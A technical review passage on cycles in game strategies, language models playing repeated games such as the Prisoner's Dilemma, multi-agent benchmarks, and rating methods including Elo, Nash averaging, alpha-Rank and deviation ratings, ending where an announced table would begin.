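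The argument includes a proof that long cycles exist. Suppose each player can make $n$ binary choices before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. A strategy can then use its early moves to encode its identity. Once each side has read the other's code, both follow a table that fixes which of them wins, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of $2^n$ strategies. In Go, $n$ is at least 1,000. In tic-tac-toe, the construction allows any pattern among 47 strategies.

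Nobody plays like this, so the proof doesn't show how common cycles are in practice. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore built about 1,000 programs for each of eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The programs differed in how far they searched ahead and in their random choices, and some tried to lose. For the ninth game, StarCraft, the researchers used the results of AlphaStar's league.

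Czarnecki and colleagues measured the width of each level by finding the Nash equilibrium of all the programs, removing the group of programs it used, and repeating this with the rest until none were left. When one program beats all the others, the first group has one member, while rock, paper and scissors would form a group of three. In all nine games, the largest groups were at middling strength. The StarCraft result is weaker evidence because AlphaStar's training produced each new player to beat the earlier ones, which they say distorts the shape.

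Not every game has this shape. In Blotto, players divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever has more troops on a battlefield wins it. In this game, the groups keep growing as skill increases, because the best players have to be unpredictable.

The shape matters for training. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a learner that keeps a population of past strategies and repeatedly replaces the oldest with one that beats the population on average. They always chose the weakest strategy that met this condition, to make progress as hard as possible. Small populations kept cycling through strategies. In almost all the experiments on real games, populations above a certain size reached the best strategy, because they contained enough styles to prevent cycling.

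Wang and colleagues note that, if the theory is right, games between very strong programs should rarely produce cycles, yet KataGo's attacker beats that superhuman program and loses to amateurs. This is consistent with the mathematics, which requires only that a stronger group beat a weaker one as a mixture, not that every member do so. Czarnecki and colleagues could also have missed such cases in their sampling, since they did not train any of their board-game programs to beat a particular rival.

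In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), Sanjaya, Wang and Yang looked for the same shape in over a billion records of human games from two chess websites. They sampled 120,000 games a month from the larger site, sorted players into rating bands and treated each band as a strategy. The groups were largest and three-way cycles most numerous between ratings of about 1300 and 1700, where most players also are. They suggest that many players get stuck there because they have to learn to beat so many styles. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

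The large number of games makes the chess result look stronger than it is. A rating band contains thousands of players with different styles, so averaging over it hides any cycle between individual players. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with a result predicted from Elo ratings, and those predictions can't contain a cycle. Such gaps are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players, so the method may find fewer cycles there even if they are equally common at every level.

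A different problem with counting cycles among individual players is that most pairs rarely meet. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) found that 12.4% of trios in men's professional tennis and 13.9% in women's were cycles, including pairs that had met only once. If every match were a coin flip, 25% of trios would be cycles. Even when players have a true ranking, some trios look like cycles by chance. Suppose Ann beats Bob 75% of the time and Bob beats Carl 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ann then beats Carl 90% of the time, and one match per pair produces a cycle 11% of the time. The tennis figures alone are therefore little evidence of real cycles.

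Tests with many games per pair are more reliable and can also show how much a rating depends on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), about a chess model that follows instructions on playing style, first rated chess models by their scores against a single opponent, the engine Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. It then rated them again using all 64,746 games, including those the models played against one another. The CHSM8 models gained about 115 points, and two of them overtook Stockfish, while several models that had done well against Stockfish fell. The results still contained some cycles that a single rating per model could not fit, so the margins of error on the new ratings are too narrow.

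## Language models playing games against one another

KataGo and AlphaStar learned their games by playing them millions of times. A general-purpose language model usually gets no such practice. It receives a text prompt containing the rules and the moves so far, and answers with its next move. Its strategy can therefore depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model, so a ranking of language models can change when the prompt is reworded, even if the opponents stay the same.

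### Language models among the classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Six began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model (Gemini) and an OpenAI model (GPT). Every pair played a match with the usual payoffs, and each round had a fixed chance of being the last. The models were given that chance and the history of the match, and they wrote out their reasoning before each move. They made 31,949 decisions in all.

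Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, the researchers multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded to a whole number. In one run they also put a player that moves at random back into the population in every phase. The seventh tournament had 20 players: four copies each of three language models, the random player and a program called Bayesian. Bayesian estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply to the most likely one.

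| Language models | Chance of stopping after each round | Gemini's copies, start to end | OpenAI's copies, start to end | Most copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | win-stay, lose-shift, 6 |
| The same | 25% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | tit for tat, 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 | Bayesian, 7 |
| The same | 25% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | no change |
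| The same | 75% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 | Gemini, 16 |
| The same, with random newcomers | 10% | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2 | Bayesian and generous tit for tat, 4 each |
| The same, with Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 4 to 6 | 4 to 3 | Bayesian and Gemini, 6 each |

The one lopsided result came when matches had a 75% chance of stopping after each round, and so lasted 1.33 rounds on average. Against tit for tat, always cooperating then earns 4 points a match and always defecting earns 5.33, so retaliation comes too late to protect cooperators. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and the OpenAI model in 95.7%. By the fourth phase, only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat were left. Suspicious tit for tat also opens with a defection, so the two defected against each other and earned the same.

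Averaged over the tournament, however, Gemini scored 2.207 points per move and the OpenAI model 2.171. This is probably because the two averages cover different sets of opponents. The OpenAI model had died out by the third phase, when some players still cooperated, but Gemini's average includes the last phases, when nearly everybody defected and earned 1 point per move.

The mix of strategies hardly changed in the tournaments with a 25% chance of stopping, which Payne and Alloui-Cros took as a sign of a stable equilibrium. Rounding in the selection rule is a simpler explanation. A strategy with two copies has to beat the average by about 12% to gain a third, and fall about 13% short to lose one. The run in which nothing changed therefore shows only that every strategy, even the random player, stayed within that range. A strategy with four copies has to beat the average by only 6% to gain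 another, so the rule favors strategies that are already common, whatever the payoffs.

In the three tournaments with the newer models and a 10% chance of stopping, the OpenAI model finished ahead of Gemini among the classic strategies but behind it in the other two fields. The difference between fields may explain this, but so could chance, because each tournament ran only once, with matches of random length, and the two models finished only one to three copies apart. Chance could also explain why win-stay, lose-shift grew to six copies alongside the older language models but stayed at two alongside the newer ones.

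Gemini cooperated in 85% of its moves among the classic strategies and in 92.5% among other language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that it recognized more capable opponents. However, each model saw only its current match, so it had no information about the rest of the field. In both fields, Gemini cooperated 99.2% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. More cooperative partners would produce more such rounds and so raise its cooperation rate even if its strategy stayed the same.

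### The best model for each game, and for each opponent

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, in five games: the stag hunt, Blotto, Chicken, a Cournot duopoly and a Vickrey auction. Every pair of models played a single round of each game 300 times. Chicken is another name for Hawk–Dove, with players choosing to dare or swerve. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy against any opponent is to bid what the prize is worth to you.

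The table shows the average score of the three models that came first in at least one game, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Game | Granite 4.1 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 35B | Lowest of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | **87.5** | 69.9 | 83.7 | 69.6 |
| Blotto | **50.6** | 50.4 | 50.3 | 48.5 |
| Cournot duopoly | 26.0 | **48.9** | 42.0 | 7.8 |
| Stag hunt | 74.3 | 75.7 | **77.2** | 56.1 |
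| Vickrey auction | **74.3** | 73.8 | 71.4 | 69.4 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked first in the Cournot duopoly and ninth of ten in Chicken. Granite 4.1 3B, one of the two smallest models, won three games, but its leads in Blotto and the auction are within the margin of error, as is Qwen's lead in the stag hunt. Mammadli and colleagues found that all the models play Blotto in much the same way, spreading their troops evenly, so there is little difference to rank them by.

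These differences come from the rules of the games, since the ten opponents were the same in every game. But a model's rank within a game still depends on its opponents. In Chicken, Granite 4.1 3B never dared, while the 8B version dared in 96% of rounds and came last. Swerving beats daring only if enough opponents dare, so the 8B version would have come out ahead in a more cautious set of models. In the Cournot duopoly, the Llama and Qwen models produced aggressively, while most of the six Granite and Mistral models held back. An aggressive producer profits from a restrained rival much as a Hawk profits from a Dove.

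Single results are also very noisy. Mammadli and colleagues measured how many repetitions a smaller sample needed to rank two models in the same order as the full 300. To agree 95% of the time, the sample needed 20 repetitions for the Cournot duopoly and 200 for Blotto. In studies of ordinary question-and-answer tests, about five repetitions made the results much more stable.

One experiment tested how much it helps to know the opponent. A program chose which of the ten models to send into a 300-round game. One version knew which model it was facing and looked up the best reply in earlier results. Another, a Thompson sampler, did not know and learned from its own results which models did well. The scores are net gains, which give equal weight to what a model earned and how cheap it was to run.

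| Game | Best single model | Selector that knows the opponent | Selector that learns by trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 91.9 | 92.8 | 85.1 |
| Blotto | 75.1 | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| Cournot duopoly | 72.6 | 80.7 | 47.7 |
| Stag hunt | 90.9 | 92.2 | 76.1 |
| Vickrey auction | 85.8 | 86.7 | 74.8 |

The figures here all come from one table, because Mammadli and colleagues warn against comparing scores between their main tables, where the opponents differ. Knowing the opponent added about one point in three games and nothing in Blotto. The only sizable gain, 8.1 points in the Cournot duopoly, is doubtful because the same table gives the informed selector's earnings there as 43.0. With those earnings, even a model that cost nothing to run could reach a net gain of only 71.5, which is less than the best single model got, so either the 8.1 or the 43.0 must be wrong.

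In every game, learning by trial did worse than always using the best single model. A player who had to discover the opponent's habits during play would have done better in these tests with a good all-round model, though finding one takes a round robin against the right set of opponents.

### Evolution from two starting mixes

In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four language models, each from a different Chinese lab, for complete strategies instead of single moves. The models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. For each of three prompt styles, each model described 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, turned the descriptions into code so that differences in the four models' programming skill would not affect the results.

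Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, a player drew a strategy at random from the 25 for its attitude. The populations evolved by a Moran process. At each step, one player was copied and the copy replaced a randomly chosen player. Higher scorers were more likely to be copied, and the process ran until all players had the same attitude. Half of the simulations started with four players of each attitude and half with eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral. Each setting ran 500 times.

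If all attitudes earned the same, the aggressive one would take over by chance in a third of the runs that started balanced and in two thirds of those that started with an aggressive majority. The table compares these rates with the results for the 12 combinations of model and prompt style.

| Errors in moves | Aggressive players at the start | Expected takeovers by chance | Actual takeovers, average | Range | Combinations where takeover was the most common ending |
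|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 12 | 33% | 12.5% | 1–23% | 0 |
| None | 8 of 12 | 67% | 42% | 17–70% | 10 |
| 10% | 4 of 12 | 33% | 35% | 25–44% | 6, and one tie |
| 10% | 8 of 12 | 67% | 68% | 55–80% | 12 |

Without errors, changing the starting mix made aggression the most common ending in 10 of 12 combinations. With errors, it did so in only five and broke a tie in another, because aggression was already the most common ending in the rest.

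Most of this effect comes from a head start in numbers, not from a change in which strategy does better. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies, written from the most direct prompt, never cooperated and earned about 1 point a round against every opponent. When eight of the 12 players were aggressive, cooperative players averaged 1.54 points and aggressive ones 1.00. Selection therefore favored cooperation, but in such a small group the aggressive players still took over by chance in 19% of runs.

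GLM-5.1 shows a different pattern when the prompt describes the game as a real-world situation. At the balanced start, its cooperative strategies averaged 2.33 points a round and its aggressive ones 1.95. With an aggressive majority, the aggressive strategies averaged 1.74 and the cooperative ones 1.67. This is positive frequency dependence, as in the stag hunt. Among the combinations without errors, this is the only one in which aggression took over in a larger share of runs (70%) than its starting share of the population.

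No population combined strategies from different labs, so the study can't show what happens when agents from those labs meet. All 500 runs also used the same 75 strategies, so the margins of error don't account for chance variation in which strategies a model wrote.

### Noise and the wording of the prompt

When 10% of moves were errors, aggressive players took over about as often as they would have if all attitudes had earned the same payoff. On average, cooperation lost the advantage it had without errors. But the models also wrote separate strategies for the noisy games, so the errors alone may not explain the difference.

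The wording of the prompt mattered too. One style described the game directly, another had the model criticize and rewrite its first answer, and the third disguised the game as something like a trade negotiation. In runs without errors that started with an aggressive majority, aggressive players took over an average of 30% of the time with the direct prompt, 45% with the rewritten answers and 53% with the disguised game. That 23-point spread is close to the 30 points that the starting mix added. Labs differed less in the balanced population that Zúñiga Bolívar used to compare them. With the direct prompt and no errors, takeover rates ranged from 1% for Qwen to 9% for DeepSeek, and four of the six differences between pairs of labs were statistically significant.

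Zúñiga Bolívar used a different model to translate a tenth of the strategies into code again. The share of aggressive takeovers moved by at most four percentage points, but five of the 12 combinations switched between mostly cooperative and mostly neutral endings. The results for aggression are therefore fairly reliable, but the ranking of cooperation and neutrality isn't.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, also noted that the prompt strongly affects how a model plays. They tried several versions and kept the one that gave the most consistent results, which makes the measurements steadier but hides how much the wording matters. Their models played 240 classic strategies and did at least as well as tit for tat. But they report wins and point leads over opponents, and these measures put tit for tat at a disadvantage because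 it can never outscore an opponent.

### Programs that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested three instructions against one another, using the same model, Kimi K2, for every player. One kind of player was told to maximize its score, and a second to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. A third was allowed to mislead the opponent wherever that helped.

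Each player wrote a program to choose its moves, and the program received the opponent's source code as input. This allows agreements that are impossible in the ordinary game. Suppose a program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3, while a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium, called a program equilibrium. Cooperation breaks down if the two programs differ by even a single character.

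Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if it is the opponent's color, the opponent loses 2 points. Over ten rounds, each player in a pair rewrote its program after seeing the opponent's previous one. The researchers repeated this ten times. To find out which of the three kinds of player would spread, they put the average payoffs between the kinds into a matrix and applied the replicator equation.

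In the Coin Game, the score maximizers took over the population from any mixed start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation can survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are simple to write as programs, while the Coin Game requires planning in space and time.

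The winner therefore depended on the mix in one game but not in the other, although both used the same model and the same three instructions. The exact boundary between the two outcomes is less certain because it depends on averages from a few runs. It is also unclear how much reading the opponent's code contributed. The programs analyzed it most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play.

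### Testing an agent as the majority and as a visitor

Simulating evolution can show how a strategy does at different population shares, but testing it at a few chosen shares takes less computation. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, most of the traffic.

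Melting Pot is a set of more than 80 test scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error. Each scenario combines a game world, where the tested agents can practice beforehand, with a background population of agents they never met in training. In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the background population, and in visitor mode, the background population outnumbers them. In a third mode, every player is a copy of the same agent. The score is the average payoff of the tested agents alone.

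Hawk–Dove shows why one mode isn't enough. Suppose eight players all play one another, with the payoffs used earlier in this report, and the background players always use the other strategy.

| Tested strategy | Visitor: one against seven | Resident: seven and one outsider | All eight the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 2 | −0.57 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |

Hawk scores very well as a visitor and very badly as a resident, and Dove does the reverse. Scoring only the tested agents also leaves out their effect on everyone else, so Leibo and colleagues propose measuring the background players' payoffs as a secondary figure, which would reveal an extortioner that does well as a visitor. In their tests, agents trained to maximize the group's total reward often coped less well with unfamiliar players than agents trained to maximize their own reward.

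*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the resident and visitor modes. A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference then applied the approach to language models, as Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a simulator in which agents act by writing text. The contest's five settings included haggling over prices, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all built on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as memory and calculation tools, so teams with more money couldn't use a stronger model.

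Smith and colleagues kept the resident and visitor modes but changed the measure from payoffs to performance in scenarios where an agent scored well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. They included some uncooperative background players to check that agents could protect themselves. Teams practiced on public scenarios, and the organizers then tested their agents on 14 hidden ones. Finally, the best agents played one another.

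The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result, 0, to the best, 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. The same three agents ranked highest under Elo and three other ranking methods, which suggests that the top three didn't depend on the choice of method. The average covers both modes, so it doesn't show whether agents did worse as the majority or as visitors.

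Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes produced text that had nothing to do with the task, so the low scores are poor evidence about what current models can do. The organizers also warned that several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, possibly because they had tuned their agents to the public ones. But the hidden scenarios changed the time, the place, the number of players and the background players together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from meeting unfamiliar opponents.

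## Ratings that choose how much each opponent counts

A tournament's entry list determines how much each kind of opponent counts. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a tournament between one rock, one paper and one scissors ends in a three-way tie. Adding a clone, an exact copy of one of the entrants, breaks the tie.

| Field | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A second rock | 0 | +1 | −1 |
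| A second paper | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| A second scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Any of the three can come first, depending on which one somebody enters twice.

Elo ratings shift in the same way. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of three agents where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90% of games. All three get the same rating. By the paper's figures, adding a second copy of C raises B's rating by 63 points and lowers A's by 63, though fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same win rates gives a change of 72 points. Someone could therefore inflate B's rating by entering more copies of C.

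Tests can be clones too. In another of their examples, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 points over three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task, which is the last agent's specialty, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88 and reverses the ranking.

Near-copies are hard for organizers to spot and remove by hand in a large field, partly because two programs with different code can play almost identically. Nine of the top 20 Exploding Kittens agents came from one training run, and two of the four strategies in one of Snashall and Cliff's trading markets were near-copies.

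### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a rule that works out the weights from the results themselves. They called it Nash averaging, and it has four steps:

1. Turn each win rate $p_{ij}$ into log-odds, $a_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$. An even match gives 0, a 99% win rate gives 4.6 and a 1% win rate gives −4.6.
2. Imagine two raters who each pick an entrant without knowing the other's pick. A rater's payoff is the log-odds that their entrant beats the other rater's, so one rater gains what the other loses. Raters may also pick at random with set probabilities.
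3. Find the Nash equilibrium of the raters' game. If there are several, take the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which measures how evenly a mix spreads its weight.
4. Rate each entrant by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix $p^*$. This is the sum $(Ax)_i$ again, with the equilibrium weights in place of the population shares.

No single entrant beats the equilibrium mix on average, so no rating can be above zero. Every entrant with weight in the mix is rated exactly zero.

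Step 3 always gives a single answer. In a game like this, any blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. If two different equilibria tied for the highest entropy, a half-and-half blend of them would have even higher entropy, so a tie is impossible.

In a field of two rocks, one paper and one scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, any mix with a third on paper, a third on scissors and a third shared between the rocks is an equilibrium. The entropy is highest when the rocks share equally, so each gets a sixth. Paper then scores $\tfrac16 + \tfrac16 - \tfrac13 = 0$, scissors scores $\tfrac13 - \tfrac16 - \tfrac16 = 0$, and each rock also scores 0. In a plain average, the two rocks make up half the field, which raises paper's score because it beats both.

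The same thing happens with any number of copies in any field. Copies give an opponent identical results, so the opponent's average depends only on their total weight, not on how it is divided among them. Voting theorists already wanted this property for elections, where two similar candidates can split the vote. Nicolaus Tideman, whose program came second in Axelrod's first tournament, proposed it as a test for voting rules in 1987.

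Balduzzi and colleagues also worked out two extreme cases. If the Bradley–Terry model fits every pair, the top-rated entrant gets all the weight, and everyone else is rated by how far they fall below it. If each entrant's log-odds average out to zero, as in rock–paper–scissors, all entrants get equal weight, so Nash averaging gives the same result as a plain average.

### A tie between humans and programs on Atari games

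Balduzzi and colleagues illustrated the rule with published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, then a standard test for programs that learn by trial and error. The agents included a human player and a program that moved at random. The opponents here are games, so one rater picks agents that score high and the other picks games on which agents score low. In the original version, each rater picked both an agent and a game, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that the simpler version described here gives the same ratings.

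The human tied for first place with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had looked better than humans because the collection had too many games that suited programs and too few that tested human skills.

The human's tie with the best programs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule produces a tie whenever it gives weight to more than one agent. The tie means that some selection of games puts the human level with the best programs, but not that this selection is a fair sample of what matters. Balduzzi and colleagues also used a standard solver that finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one with the highest entropy, and this could have changed the other agents' ratings.

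### α-Rank

Nash averaging needs a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Outside such games, even the highest-entropy equilibrium can change when somebody adds a clone of an existing strategy. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in Chicken, where each driver can swerve or go straight. With the paper's payoffs, the game has three equilibria. In two of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and in the third each swerves with probability 11/12.

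The random equilibrium has the highest entropy, 0.574 for the two drivers together against 0 for the others. If each driver also gets a copy of "go straight", a driver who goes straight can choose between the copies at random. This raises the entropy of the one-sided equilibria to 0.693, but that of the random equilibrium only to 0.689, because its drivers rarely go straight. The rule then picks a different equilibrium, so the ratings change.

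*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much time an evolving population would spend on each strategy, instead of looking for an equilibrium. The population starts with $m$ players all using the same strategy. One player then switches to another strategy at random. Mutations are so rare that the new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next mutation.

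In the meantime, players compare payoffs in pairs and may copy each other. If the newcomer's payoff is higher than the old strategy's by $\Delta$, the chance that it takes over is

$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if the payoffs are equal. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly a payoff difference affects copying. The population jumps from strategy to strategy with these probabilities, and a strategy's rating is the share of time that the population spends on it in the long run.

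In rock–paper–scissors with 50 players and $\alpha = 0.1$, a single paper player in a population of rocks earns 1 and the rocks earn −1 against it, so $\Delta = 2$. Paper takes over 18% of the time, nine times as often as it would by chance. A single scissors player among rocks takes over about once in 100,000 attempts. The population therefore cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, spending a third of its time on each strategy.

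Adding a clone of rock spoils this, because a population of scissors then has two strategies that can replace it and therefore lasts half as long as a population of paper. The population plays paper 40% of the time and each of the other three strategies 20% of the time. Paper comes first, as it does with a plain average.

α-Rank can handle games with more than two players and games in which the players have different roles, using one population for each role. In the version with a single population, Omidshafiei and colleagues count only what two strategies earn against each other and leave out what each earns against its own copies. This makes no difference in Go, where a program wins half its games against itself. But in the 200-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a constant defector gets 204 points from tit for tat and tit for tat gets 199, so defection would rank above tit for tat. Two populations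 avoid the problem. A defector who meets a population of tit for tat players still gets 204, but a tit for tat player in the same position gets 600.

### No rule of learning reaches equilibrium in every game

Omidshafiei and colleagues objected to rating by Nash equilibrium because finding one takes too much computation in general games, there may be many, and players who learn or evolve often never reach one. Under the replicator equation, for example, a population never reaches the equilibrium of rock–paper–scissors with equal stakes, though it might under a different rule for how strategies spread.

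Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, considered continuous, non-random rules that move players from one set of mixed strategies to the next and leave them where they are if they are already at an equilibrium. They proved that no such rule converges to equilibrium in every game. A rule counts as converging only if some quantity falls steadily until the players reach equilibrium and is the same at all equilibria that connect to one another.

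The counterexample has two players with three strategies each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all mixed strategies has no hole, but a thin band around the loop does. If every starting point flowed to the loop in the required way, the whole space would shrink smoothly onto the band, which is impossible for the same reason that a rubber sheet can't shrink onto its rim without tearing.

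The theorem's counterexample depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, which almost no game has. For games without them, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that does converge, in which players choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But they have to find that equilibrium first, and nobody knows a fast way to do so. The theorem also doesn't cover random rules, since players who switch strategies at random eventually land near an equilibrium.

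Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, think the real obstacle to reaching equilibrium is computation. They conjecture that no rule with quickly computable steps can reach it in every game, unless equilibria turn out to be easy to find. They prove this for two families of rules, one of which moves straight to a chosen equilibrium. They also show that the usual kind of proof probably can't settle the general case.

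This weakens a common reason for trusting equilibrium weights, the idea that players will eventually reach equilibrium. It doesn't affect the calculation in Nash averaging, because fast methods exist for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings*, published in February 2025 by Marris, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduces a rating rule that ignores clones in games of any kind, with any number of players. The rule uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is looser than a Nash equilibrium. An imaginary referee draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from a list of probabilities. The list is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the referee and always playing one fixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the referee draws each player's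 strategy independently.

The rating of a strategy is what a player would gain by switching to it from the referee's choices:

$$r_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\left[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\right].$$

Here $\sigma(a)$ is the probability that the referee draws the combination $a$, $G_p$ is the payoff to player $p$, and $a_{-p}$ is what everyone else plays. In equilibrium no player gains by switching, so ratings are zero or negative. A rating of zero means a player would lose nothing by switching to that strategy.

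A game usually has many such equilibria, and Marris and colleagues choose the strictest. They find the probabilities that minimize the largest gain from switching, then fix the ratings of the strategies whose gain equals this minimum. They repeat this for the remaining strategies until all have a rating. Each round is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

Adding a clone of an existing strategy leaves the original ratings unchanged. Switching to the clone gains exactly what switching to the original gains, so the clone adds no new condition. The referee can divide probability between the two copies in any way without changing what anyone earns, and the clone gets the same rating as the strategy it copies. Adding a mix of existing strategies also leaves the original ratings unchanged, and the mix gets the average of their ratings, weighted by their shares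 in the mix.

Marris and colleagues demonstrate this on a lopsided rock–paper–scissors. Rock wins 4 from scissors, paper wins 2 from rock, scissors wins 1 from paper, and both players lose 8 if they choose the same move. A fourth entrant plays all three moves in the equilibrium proportions. By plain average, rock ranks first at −2.21, followed by paper at −2.46, the equilibrium mixture at −2.59 and scissors at −3.46. All four have equal deviation ratings. When the researchers filled the field with mixtures that mostly played paper, scissors ranked first by plain average, but the deviation ratings were still equal.

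The rule can also correct a weakness in how Nash averaging treats tasks. Nash averaging weights tasks as if they were chosen by a player who wants agents to score badly. That player will pick the hardest tasks, even if they do little to show which agent is better. Marris and colleagues instead use three players. Two each pick an agent and try to outscore the other, and the third picks a task and earns the size of the gap between their scores, so a task that every agent fails earns the third player nothing.

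They tried this on later Atari results, again with 20 agents. The human was 18th by plain average and 7th by deviation rating, while three programs shared first place. They also rated language models on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, each strong on a different task.

Marris and colleagues also tested whether deviation ratings help to improve a set of agents. They started with eight random strategies per player, repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones, and measured how far the set was from an equilibrium of the full game. Plain averages and deviation ratings both narrowed the distance in a small poker game, but only deviation ratings did in a bargaining game where both sides can gain. The average payoff improved no more with deviation ratings than with plain averages.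 The results from these two small games are modest evidence that deviation ratings pick strategies that are hard to exploit, but not that they pick strategies that earn more.

### What Elo captures

Elo is easier to explain than ratings based on equilibria, and it doesn't need results for every pair of players. Its best-known fault is that it can't represent cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that it can also fail to rank players correctly when they have a consistent order. This happens in some simple games that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. The paper's own rating system predicted results in real games significantly better than Elo did.

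Suppose Ann beats Bob and Carl in 51% of games each, and Bob beats Carl in 99%. Head to head, the order is Ann, Bob, Carl. But when all pairs meet equally often, Elo ranks players by the number of games they win. Bob wins 74% of his games and Ann wins 51% of hers, so Elo puts Bob first.

Nash averaging gives Ann all the weight and a rating of 0. Bob and Carl both get −0.04, the log-odds of winning 49% of games, even though Bob almost always beats Carl. Elo measures how many games each player would win against this particular field, while Nash averaging measures how each player does against the strongest team. Someone who expects to meet many opponents like Carl should prefer Bob.

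Cycles are common enough among trained game players that a single number per player can forecast pairings badly. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at three Go programs, two versions of AlphaGo and the older Zen. One version of AlphaGo won 70% of its games against the other, the other won all its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the first. Elo ratings gave the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program two extra numbers to describe its place in the cycle, and picked the right favorite in all three. The extra numbers improve forecasts but don't produce a ranking.

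### Tests with a limited number of games

All the proofs about clones assume exact results, but real evaluations have only samples. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares rating methods by how quickly they find the correct ranking. In each round, an algorithm chooses two agents and a task, receives one noisy score for each agent, and updates its ranking.

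Most of the tests used invented data with eight agents and 50 tasks. The researchers drew a true ranking and gave each task a scrambled version of it. They measured error as a number between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the true top three an algorithm misses and how many pairs among those three it puts in the wrong order. The table shows this error averaged over 10,000 rounds, so a lower number means the algorithm got close to the right answer sooner.

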